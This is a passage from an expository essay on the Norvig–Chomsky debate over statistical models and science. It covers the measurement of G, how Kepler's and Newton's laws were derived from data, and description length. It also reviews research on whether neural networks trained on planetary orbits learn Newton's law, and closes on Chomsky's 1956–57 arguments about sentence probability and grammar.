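The small mass cancels, and everything on the right side of the equation is a length, an angle, a time or a mass that an experimenter can measure. Cavendish compared the pull of his lead balls with the pull of the Earth and reported the Earth's density, rather than writing his result this way.

More than 200 experiments have followed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference page *Newtonian constant of gravitation* gives the current recommended value as 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with an uncertainty of 0.00015 × 10⁻¹¹, or 22 parts in a million. The recommendation comes from CODATA, an international committee that evaluates measurements of the constants of nature. The constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism has an uncertainty about 100,000 times smaller, according to Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to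 pin down*.

CODATA's number is an average of 16 results published between 1982 and 2019, which range from 6.6719 to 6.6756. The committee gives more weight to results with smaller stated uncertainties. If experiment i found the value Gᵢ with uncertainty uᵢ, then, leaving aside a few small correlations between experiments,

G = Σ(Gᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

CODATA's value for the gravitational constant minimises the sum of the squared errors, with each error divided by that experiment's uncertainty. Norvig's second step is therefore literally true, because CODATA trains a model with one parameter on 16 data points.

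However, Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculated that the data points scatter about 3.5 times as widely as their stated uncertainties allow. To account for this scatter, CODATA multiplies every stated uncertainty by 3.9, which widens the margin of error without changing the average.

In April 2026 NIST announced the result of a ten-year attempt to find out why measurements of the gravitational constant disagree. Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues repeated a French experiment that had produced one of the highest values, using the same apparatus, shipped from France to Maryland. Four cylinders on a turntable attract four smaller ones on a disk that hangs from a ribbon about as thick as a human hair. The team measured how far the disk turned, as Cavendish had done, and also the voltage that electrodes needed to hold it still. It made both measurements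 with copper cylinders and then with sapphire ones, in case the material made a difference.

Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the answer towards the French one, so a colleague, Patrick Abbott, altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret amount and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger opened it on stage at a conference in July 2024. After two more years of analysis, the team published a value of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 0.0235 per cent below the French result. Its uncertainty, according to Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure*, is 0.00038 × 10⁻¹¹, so the value is compatible with CODATA's but clearly different from the French result, which came from the same apparatus.

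The team's own measurements do not agree very well either:

| Masses | Method | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Stated uncertainty (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Voltage holds the disk still | 6.673642 | 23 |
| Copper | Disk turns freely | 6.674021 | 30 |
| Sapphire | Voltage holds the disk still | 6.672637 | 38 |
| Sapphire | Disk turns freely | 6.673636 | 94 |

NIST described the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical, but with the voltage method the sapphire value is about 150 parts per million lower, several times the stated uncertainty. Kumar found that the torque was about 1.9 trillionths of a newton metre larger when the disk turned freely, with both copper and sapphire masses. A calibration error should have grown in proportion to the torque, which was more than twice as large with copper. A constant difference looks more like a small stray twist in one of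 the two methods, and the apparatus could be tested for that.

Norvig speaks of random experimental error, but the errors in G mostly seem not to cancel out, since each laboratory probably has its own undiscovered disturbance that recurs whenever the measurement is repeated. The errors could in principle be a sign of unknown physics, although Michael Ross, a physicist outside the team, told Science News that this would "completely break physics". Either way, the 16 numbers are far from unanalysed data, because each comes from years of work to separate one weak cause from all the others. Chomsky can therefore accept the example, since he had never disputed fitting a parameter to controlled experiments.

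### Orbits without G

Newton predicted the motions of the planets without a value for G. Rothleitner and Schlamminger explain that people in Newton's time stated laws as ratios, so the *Principia* has no such constant. Siméon Denis Poisson probably introduced one in 1811, and its symbol G seems to date from 1885.

The reason nobody missed it becomes clear from a circular orbit. A planet that circles the Sun at distance r in a time T accelerates towards the Sun at 4π²r/T². The Sun, with mass M, pulls a planet of mass m with a force GMm/r², and dividing by m gives an acceleration of GM/r². Therefore

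4π²r/T² = GM/r², and so T² = 4π²r³/(GM)

The planet's mass cancels, and G appears only in the product GM, where M is the mass of the Sun. The Earth's orbit alone is enough to calculate GM. With r = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres and T = 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds, it is 1.327 × 10²⁰ m³ s⁻². LibreTexts' *Astronomical Data* lists it to twelve digits, as 1.32712440041 × 10²⁰, while physicists know G itself to about five. If a better experiment raised G by one per cent, astronomers would lower their estimate of the Sun's mass by one per cent, and the predicted orbits would not change.

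Dividing the equation for one planet by the equation for another cancels even the product, leaving (T₁/T₂)² = (r₁/r₂)³, so only the orbits need to be measured. Newton's comparison between the Moon and a falling stone also works without a constant. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/3,600 of the stone's, or 9.81/3,600 = 0.0027 m/s². Calculating the acceleration from the Moon's distance and the length of the month gives the same figure.

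Norvig's argument still holds if GM replaces G, because astronomers also set GM from data. But Newton's case for the law depended on the form of the equation, above all on the square of the distance, and not on the value of any constant.

### Where the square came from

Norvig treats the form of the law as given and only G as trained. But the form also came from data, by steps a reader can repeat with a calculator.

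Suppose that a planet's period depends on some power of its distance from the Sun, so that T = aᵖ, where a is the distance in multiples of the Earth's and T is the period in years. The Earth is no help in finding p, because 1 to any power is 1. Strobel, in *Planet Tables*, gives Mars a distance of 1.524 and a period of 686.98 days, which is 1.8808 years. Taking logarithms,

p = ln 1.8808 / ln 1.524 ≈ 1.4993

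One planet can always fix one parameter, so Mars cannot test the rule. The other planets can, and they lie well outside the range of the data that set p:

| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Period (years) | Prediction with p = 1.4993 | Prediction with p = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.85 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.539 | 29.46 | 29.41 | 29.46 |
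| Uranus | 19.182 | 84.01 | 83.84 | 84.01 |
| Neptune | 30.06 | 164.79 | 164.42 | 164.81 |

A rule fitted to Mars alone gives Saturn's period to within a fifth of one per cent. Rounding the exponent p to 3/2 improves the rule for the three outermost planets and gives Kepler's third law, which Johannes Kepler found in 1618. Modern tables of distances come from calculations that already assume the law of gravitation, so the near-perfect agreement illustrates the method but isn't independent evidence. Kepler's distances came from geometry and Tycho Brahe's naked-eye observations.

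The square in Newton's law follows from the 3/2 in Kepler's. If T = Crᵖ for some constant C, then the acceleration of a planet on a circular orbit is

4π²r/T² = (4π²/C²) × r¹⁻²ᵖ

With p = 3/2, the exponent is 1 − 3 = −2, so the acceleration falls with the square of the distance. With the unrounded p, it would be −1.9986. The law's dependence on mass also comes from data. LibreTexts gives Jupiter almost 3,000 times the mass of Mars, yet both planets obey the same rule. The Sun must therefore pull on each planet in proportion to the planet's mass, so that the mass cancels out of the acceleration.

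Newton had a much more sensitive test of the exponent. Under an exact inverse-square law, the point where a planet comes closest to the Sun stays in the same place. If the force falls as 1/r^q with q slightly different from 2, that point shifts by about 360° × (1/√(3 − q) − 1) on every orbit. For Mars, q = 1.9986 would mean a backward shift of a quarter of a degree per orbit, or about 13 degrees a century. Mars's closest point actually moves forward by less than half a degree a century, mostly because other planets pull on Mars.

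Astronomers have treated the exponent as a parameter to adjust. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the 2 to 2.00000016, because the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) By the formula above, this value produces the extra 43 arcseconds. The altered law fit Mercury's orbit well but gave the wrong motion for the Moon. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion with no number adjusted to fit it.

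There is therefore a stronger case for Norvig's view than the one he made. In 2019 he defined training as selecting a model from a collection, and by that definition Kepler and Newton trained the form of the law as well as its constant. But his definition takes the collection as given, and somebody first had to guess that a planet's period depends on a power of its distance from the Sun. Kepler had spent more than twenty years on other ideas, including a scheme that spaced the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another. A defender of Chomsky could argue that the scientific work is finding the right collection, and that picking its best member is easy.

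### What Newton added to Kepler

Newton's law adds almost nothing to Kepler's for the periods of the planets, but the same equation also covers a falling stone, the Moon, the tides, comets and the moons of Jupiter. It also accounts for Kepler's constant, which depends on the mass of the central body. Dividing the Sun's GM by the Earth's shows that the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth, without needing the value of G.

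Newton's law also corrects Kepler's. A planet pulls on the Sun as well, so the mass in the formula for the period should be the sum of the two masses. For most planets the change is too small to show in the table above. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and including it shortens the calculated period from 11.868 years to 11.862. The measured period is 11.86 years, so Newton's theory explains the small error in Jupiter's row.

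The planets also pull on one another, which Kepler's ellipses leave out. *Planetary Orbital Elements*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the best-fitting ellipses over 250 years. Each ellipse has six numbers that drift at constant rates, which makes twelve parameters per planet. The fit is good to about 25 arcseconds for the four inner planets but misses Saturn by about 600, a third of the apparent width of the Moon. Jupiter and Saturn disturb each other in a cycle of about 900 years, which a steady drift can't reproduce. A calculation with Newton's law starts from seven numbers per body, for its mass, position and velocity, and reproduces the disturbance without any additional parameters.

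This comparison also complicates Norvig's remark about models with one or two parameters. Forecasting the motions of the Sun and eight planets requires 63 starting numbers in addition to G, all set from observation. The law keeps those numbers separate from the general rule, so an astronomer who turns to another star changes the numbers and keeps the equation. In a large network trained on text, by contrast, general rules and particular facts are mixed in the same billions of parameters.

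### Measuring the difference between a formula and a table

Counting parameters turns out to be a poor way to separate the law of gravitation from Norvig's quadrillion word probabilities. Norvig's handshake example makes a good test. The justices' handshakes follow the formula n(n − 1)/2, and a table gives the same answers for up to nine justices. The table seems to have ten parameters. But someone could write its entries one after another, two digits each, as a single number:

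0.00000103061015212836

This is a model with one parameter, and it is still the table. The number of digits matters more than the number of parameters.

*Description length* makes this idea precise. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, a lecture by a linguist who thinks that the training of language models neglects half of it, states the rule as choosing the hypothesis H that minimises

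|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the length of the hypothesis written out in full, and |D:H| is the length of the data D when encoded using the hypothesis. The encoding only has to include corrections where the hypothesis gets the data wrong, so data that it predicts perfectly add no length.

A crude measure of description length counts characters. The formula n(n − 1)/2 has eight, while the table for zero to nine justices has fifteen digits, even without spaces. Both predict the data perfectly, so the formula is the better choice because it is shorter. For up to 99 people the table has 334 digits and the formula still has eight. With only zero to four justices, though, the table has five digits and is the better choice. Description length favours a general rule only once there are enough data to make the rule shorter than the table. This seems right, since five small numbers are weak evidence for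 any rule.

A tenth justice adds 45 to the data. The formula already gives that number, so its length stays at eight symbols, while the table needs two more digits. As Norvig argues, the formula and the table are equivalent up to nine justices, but scientists seldom limit themselves to a fixed range in advance.

He also gives a third version, which derives the same formula by having each justice count only the handshakes with more junior colleagues, so the total is 0 + 1 + 2 and so on. Norvig thinks the reasoning behind the formula might help with other problems, such as counting the handshakes after a hockey game, when each player shakes hands with the opposing team. With n players on each side there are n² handshakes, so the formula for justices gives the wrong answer, but the idea of counting pairs still applies. Character counts do not measure that idea, so description length captures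 only part of what people mean by insight.

Applied to the planets, the method selects what astronomers prefer. The exponent 3/2 is shorter to write than 1.4993 and leaves smaller errors to correct for Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. For the periods alone, Kepler's law is at least as short as Newton's. Newton's law is the better choice when the data also include the Moon, comets, tides and the drift of Saturn, because one equation then replaces many separate rules.

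The measure has two weaknesses. First, the length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to write it, so a notation with a special symbol for Hall's exponent would make his law look simple. Changing the language can add at most the length of the rules for translating between the two, which hardly matters with a great deal of data but can change the result with only five planets. Second, a short description can be false. The ideal gas law is very short but fails for steam that is about to condense.

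### Whether large models can be short descriptions

Description length seems at first to count heavily against models like Shannon's. A quadrillion word probabilities take 10¹⁵ bits, even at one bit each. A trillion words of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 17 bits per word, or 1.7 × 10¹³ bits. The model would be about sixty times longer than the text it summarises.

Norvig's reply to Chomsky's point about the child also answers this. He writes that nobody learns so many parameters one by one, and that the right method sets huge numbers of near-zero parameters at once, by smoothing or by *regularisation*, which penalises a model for parameters far from zero. A trillion words contain at most a trillion different three-word sequences, so at least 99.9 per cent of the quadrillion parameters belong to sequences that never occurred, and one short rule can set them all. Regularisation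 also acts as a rough penalty on the length of the hypothesis.

A defender of large models can extend the argument to them, because any model that gives probabilities to words can also be used to compress text. A word with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten, so training a model to predict better is the same as making |D:H| shorter. Whether the total shrinks depends on how much text there is. In an invented but realistic example, a model has ten billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ bits. If it saves one bit per word on ten trillion words, it saves 10¹³ bits, about sixty times its own length. By this measure, a model with ten billion parameters can be a good summary of its text, just as eight characters can be a good summary of a long table.

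Language may also need a long hypothesis. Norvig points out that English speakers call an important football match "the big game" and not "the large game", and he thinks an adult knows billions of such facts. Nobody can derive them from a short principle, so any complete account of English has to list them. The motion of the planets has a very short description, but other things worth explaining may not. If language doesn't, the length of a model is no reason to call it unscientific.

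This is an argument that large models can compress in the relevant sense. It gives no evidence that a particular model has found rules, because the total length is the same whether the saving comes from a few deep regularities or millions of shallow ones. A network fitted to the number of handshakes among zero to nine justices might be compact and accurate on those cases and still output 43 for ten, instead of 45. The way to find out is to test it on ten justices, just as the rule fitted to Mars was tested on Jupiter and Saturn. Researchers have since run this kind of test on neural networks trained on planetary orbits.

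## What neural networks trained on planetary orbits learn

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the paths of simulated planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, but it did not apply the law of gravitation when the researchers gave it new problems about the same kind of orbit. Planets make a good test because astronomers themselves moved from Kepler's accurate predictions to Newton's law. Other researchers have since disputed whether the network had failed to learn the law or the test damaged what it had learned, and some have come much closer to the law by restricting what a network can learn.

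### The network and its predictions

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The stars had between half and five times the Sun's mass, and the orbits had shapes like those astronomers find around other stars. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny. The researchers recorded each solar system as a list of coordinates, with one pair for every body at intervals of either a week or six months.

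They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values between −50 and 50 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so neighbouring values are about two million kilometres apart. Each position became a pair of symbols, much like two words of text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on sequences of these symbols. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from all the earlier ones, calculating how much weight to give each.

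The predictions were accurate for solar systems that were not in the training data. Their R², the share of the variation in the data that predictions account for, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, the squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stayed where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive-bias probe

Accurate predictions cannot show whether a network uses a law, just as the table of handshakes and the formula give the same answers for up to nine justices. Vafa and colleagues therefore studied how the network generalises from a few examples. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner's predictions for other cases depend on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of those rules over others. A learner with a bias towards Newton's mechanics should make similar predictions for two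 planets with similar masses, positions and velocities.

The test, which they call an inductive-bias probe, has these steps:

1. Choose a theory and list the quantities it depends on. For a planet and its star these are two masses, a relative position and a relative velocity, six numbers in all, which together make up the *state*.
2. Invent a new quantity by adding up the six numbers with random weights, and calculate it for 100 examples.
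3. *Fine-tune* a copy of the network on these examples, which means training it a little further so that it outputs the new quantity instead of the next position.
4. Record what this copy predicts for a fixed set of other points on orbits.
5. Repeat the procedure for 100 invented quantities, with a fresh copy each time.
6. Check which points the copies treat alike.

For the last step, let m_D(x) be the prediction for point x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The similarity of two points is then

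I(x, x′) = −(average over all D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

The similarity of two points is 0 if every copy of the network gives them the same value, and it becomes more negative as the values move apart. The researchers made the same calculation for an oracle, a simple model that receives the state directly. If the network generalised by Newton's mechanics, its similarities would match the oracle's, but they did not. The network often gave similar answers for points in very different states, and different answers for points in nearly the same state.

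The comparison is not quite fair. A planet's own mass cancels out of its orbit, so the lists of positions contain almost no information about it, whereas the oracle was given the mass. A further test largely removes this problem. The researchers trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, and gave each copy of it two values from an orbit before having it predict the rest. The match with the oracle was still poor.

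### The implied force laws

The researchers also tested what the network had learned about gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated systems and used *symbolic regression* to describe what it had learned. Symbolic regression is a computer search through formulas made from a fixed set of operations, here addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and reciprocals, for one that is both short and accurate. They ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies. In the results below, r is the distance, m₁ the planet's mass and m₂ the star's:

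| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five laws leave out distance. The same search found the correct law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to an oracle, a program that averages the forces from the two examples with the most similar states. The examples were therefore good enough to recover the law from a program that already had the masses and distances.

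Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravitation for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and a formula search always returns a formula. The search would also be expected to return five unrelated formulas if the predictions followed no short formula and it was fitting their scatter. In either case, the network's outputs did not follow Newton's law.

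They tried a similar task on three language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and a number for ten of them. The numbers were forces, but the models were not told this. In the published example, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each number by the squared distance from the star gives 0.0212 both times. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is 656.5, so the number there should be 0.0212/656.5, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

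Most of the language models' answers were poor, although all three models could have stated Newton's law on request. Failing this kind of test therefore shows only that a system did not apply a law to an unlabelled problem, not that it has no access to the law.

### Why the law failed to appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. The network treated the 7,000 values of a coordinate as unrelated symbols, each starting with its own random list of 768 numbers, so it had to learn from the orbits alone that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501.

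Researchers used a *linear probe* to test how well the network represented the coordinates. They recorded the network's internal numbers and found the weighted sum of them that best matched each coordinate, without changing the network itself. The best match had an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot work out distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on their square.

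Finer rounding makes the map harder to learn. In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of values and D the number of items in the training data. Doubling the number of values therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They went on to train transformers on a simpler set of orbits, with one planet around a fixed star, and made three changes:

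- The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
- The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off into space. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than symbols at every size of training set.
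- They varied how many past positions the network could use.

The number of past positions determined what a linear probe could find inside the network:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the size and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long record of the orbit, the network could fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With two positions it had too little to fit an ellipse, and it needed something equivalent to the force. For a short time step Δt and an acceleration a, the next position is approximately

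r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the star. For example, a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. The straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987), and the pull moves it inwards by 0.04 to (0.9799, 0.1987), which is close to the true next position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

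This works only because every star in their data had the same mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but working out how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls on the planet takes a third. The stars in the 2025 simulations differed in mass by up to a factor of ten, so cutting that network's memory to two positions would not have been enough.

The network with 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, because errors in single positions matter less to an ellipse fitted through many of them. This strongly supports Chomsky's view of success. A researcher who judged the networks only by how well they fit the data would have picked the one that fits ellipses over the one that computes forces. But Norvig can point out that nobody programmed gravity into either network. The restriction to recent positions reflects a very general idea, that what happens next depends on the present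 state, not the distant past. The better predictor had evidently learned the parameters of Kepler's ellipses from the data.

### Searching for the formula directly

Other research searches for the formula itself. Pat Langley's program BACON, which dates from 1977, rediscovered Kepler's third law. Modern searches usually penalise long formulas, much as description length does. *Introduction to Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025) lists the main difficulties as noise, biased observations, the vast number of possible formulas and the lack of an objective definition of simplicity.

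In the best-known success with orbits, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law from 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their paper, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, describes how they first trained a neural network. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network took the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body, and output a vector. The program added up the vectors acting on each body, divided the sum by that body's number, and compared the result with the body's acceleration.

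They then ran a formula search on 500 examples of these arrows. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length, so the force falls with the square of the distance. The adjustable numbers turned out to be the masses, with an average error of 9.1 per cent. When the researchers put the formula in place of the network and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network from which it came, whose predictions drifted after several months.

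Much of Newton's mechanics was supplied before training. Dividing the force on each body by a single number for that body is Newton's second law, and the researchers built in the third by making the forces between each pair of bodies equal and opposite. They also made the network depend only on relative positions, trained it on randomly rotated copies of the solar system, and gave it distances as logarithms. They say the result was possible only with such assumptions. The data also depended partly on Newton's physics, because the positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates them with a gravitational model fitted to observations. The program still had to find how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and distance.

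Later systems have also relied on knowledge that people supplied:

- Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, had a program find the law in stages, as astronomers did. From the solar system it found F = 4π²mR/T² for a planet of mass m at distance R with period T, and also that T²/R³ is constant. Combining the two gives the inverse square. But the researchers had calculated each force from the orbit with Newton's second law, so the first formula was already in the data. They acknowledge that the program works within Newton's concepts. It also used double stars, which astronomers usually weigh with Newton's version of Kepler's third law, another of the program's findings.
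- *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) deals with the formula for how far the Moon runs ahead of or behind a steady motion. It describes how an earlier team had recovered the orbit of Mars from historical tables only after adding knowledge by hand, and notes that such programs usually cannot choose suitable coordinates.
- *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a system meant to work without prior physical knowledge, though it still searches only among permitted operations and a selection of concepts.
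- *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) applies a similar method to a force that acts among three bodies at once. In two of the harder versions of the experiment, the formula search found the known law in only one of its two runs.

Chomsky told the MIT panel that the successes he knew of combined statistics with properties of language, and research on orbits fits that pattern well. The programs that produced Newton's law had a good deal of mechanics built in. A much larger network with almost no mechanics built in made excellent forecasts but did not produce a law. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training because they cannot rely on extracting it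 afterwards.

The pattern weakens Norvig's position less than it may seem to. He does not claim that a model should start without prior knowledge, and Newton himself built on Kepler's laws. The formula that Lemos and colleagues found is a trained model in Norvig's sense, even though the researchers chose which models to search.

### Whether a probe can show that a law is missing

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the inductive-bias probe damages the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested the network on 50 sets of unfamiliar conditions. A linear probe on the unchanged network gave forces that had a 0.91 correlation with the true forces. After fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning also made the network's internal numbers track a planet's speed and distance from the star less well,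 but did not affect how well they tracked mass. The researchers attribute the damage to the fine-tuning data, which in their version contained only one star mass, so the network could reduce its error without using the general relation.

This is a serious objection, but it does not show that the original network had Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83 per cent of the variation, and the average error was still about 25 per cent. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. The inverse-square part contains neither mass, although the true force is proportional to both. In their simplest formula, the force grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus and Uranus. Their explanation fits the fine-tuning on our solar system, which has one star, better than it fits the larger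 experiment, in which Vafa and colleagues report drawing star masses from half to five times the Sun's.

Linear probes can mislead. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) scrambled the state of a simulated cart and pole in a reversible way, and a linear probe scored badly even though all the information was still there. When they left the state readable but added errors to the rules for how it changes, the probe scored perfectly but the predictions were wrong.

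A probe can also find a quantity that the network does not use. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, located the energy of a simulated planet inside a network, with an R² of 0.80, and replaced its value with the energy from a different state. The network's next prediction did not change in any way that depended on the energy. They note that their method can underestimate use when a network stores a quantity in several places. The network also may not need the energy, since a program can predict an orbit by applying Newton's law step by step without calculating energy.

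The inductive-bias probe avoids some of these problems because it tests what the network does rather than what it contains. But its scores can be hard to interpret, as an experiment with the board game Othello shows. Vafa and colleagues gave networks one score for treating sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, and another for treating them differently when they led to different boards. A perfect score is 1. A transformer trained to predict moves from 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained one was much better at learning a new task about the board, identifying which player had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the untrained one. Training had evidently given it useful information about the board that the two scores did not reflect.

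The same experiment suggests that a network trained only to predict keeps mainly what it needs for prediction. The trained transformer tended to confuse different boards when they allowed the same next moves, and it did not need to tell such boards apart to name a legal move. The ellipses in Liu and colleagues' networks fit this explanation, since a network can continue an ellipse without representing a force.

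No single probe can therefore prove that a network lacks a law. A poor result from fine-tuning does show that the network will not apply the law when people adapt it that way, which is how they normally use such networks. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) propose a stricter standard of checking whether a network uses a law throughout the range where the law holds. For orbits, one could test a network on stars far heavier than any in its training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would cope with unfamiliar cases and one that fits curves would not. Their own networks might do the opposite with a heavier star. The network that computes forces works from two positions, which do not reveal the star's mass, so it would apply the wrong pull. The network that fits curves has a long record and could at least detect that the planet was moving faster.

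## Whether a sentence's probability says anything about its grammar

In language, the probability of a string of words corresponds to a predicted orbit, and a grammar corresponds to the law behind the orbit. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) argued that no one could derive the grammar from the probabilities. Some of his reasons have failed, but he was right that a string's probability depends on much besides its grammar.

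### Chomsky's arguments of 1956 and 1957

The best-known example in linguistics appears in Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language*, a paper from 1956, and again in the book a year later. It consists of a sentence and its reversal:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless," are both nonsense, and Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no two words of the first had ever occurred together before. Yet English speakers read the first with normal intonation and the second like a list, with a falling tone on each word. They also remember and learn grammatical strings more easily. None of these tests depends on a string being common or meaningful.

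Chomsky was criticizing Shannon's chain of word probabilities. Basing each probability on more of the preceding words produces text that looks more like English, because longer stretches come straight from the sample. Chomsky argued that if all strings of a given length were ranked by these probabilities, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list, from top to bottom". He also claimed that no such chain, however many preceding words it used, could distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order.

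Chomsky also argued that a model with a fixed window of words cannot capture grammatical dependencies longer than that window. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* illustrates this with "I never, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment". The verb has to match the subject, however many times the speaker says "ever". If a model uses only the previous ten words, ten repetitions put "I" or "she" outside its window, so it cannot determine which verb form is correct.

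Chomsky's 1956 paper describes a slightly different machine, with three states, that can solve this problem. After an *a*, it allows any number of *b*s and then requires another *a*. After a *c*, it allows any number of *b*s and then requires another *c*. If the first *a* is replaced with "I", each *b* with "ever" and the second *a* with "fiddle", and the two *c*s with "she" and "fiddles", the machine makes the verb agree with its subject however many times "ever" comes between them.

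But English also has sentences inside sentences, as in "If either the dog slept or the cat slept, then the man left". A speaker who says "if" and then "either" must say "or" before "then". With *m* such openings, each of them "if" or "either", there are 2ᵐ possible sequences of "then" and "or" still to come, so the machine needs at least 2ᵐ states, or 1,024 for ten openings. English grammar sets no limit on the nesting, so no machine with a fixed number of states can handle every case. A single rule allows unlimited nesting by letting a sentence consist of "if", a sentence, "then" and another sentence.

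Norvig accepts this argument but says it applies only to chains of words, since grammar rules can have probabilities too. In the toy grammar with the dog and the cat, suppose that each noun is equally likely, that one noun phrase in ten includes a "that" clause, and that a verb phrase is "slept" six times in ten and "chased" plus a noun phrase otherwise. "The dog slept" then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. "The dog that chased the cat slept" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.9) × 0.6 = 0.0054. "Slept dog the" has probability zero, because no rule produces it. The linguist Steven Abney (1995) emphasised that such probabilities supplement an ordinary grammar rather than replace it.

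Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, say the 1957 argument is still used against today's language models. They call it the "String Statistics Strawman". They say it is a mistake to infer that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. Children learn language from sound, but nobody concludes that they know only patterns of sound.

### Giving an unseen sentence a probability

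In 1969 Chomsky wrote that the notion of the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless one, under any known interpretation of ...". Norvig takes Chomsky's main reason to be that a sentence nobody has said before would have probability zero, although people produce new sentences all the time. IBM's translation formula later depended on sentence probabilities, so they clearly had engineering uses. But if every new sentence really had probability zero, Chomsky's objection would be decisive.

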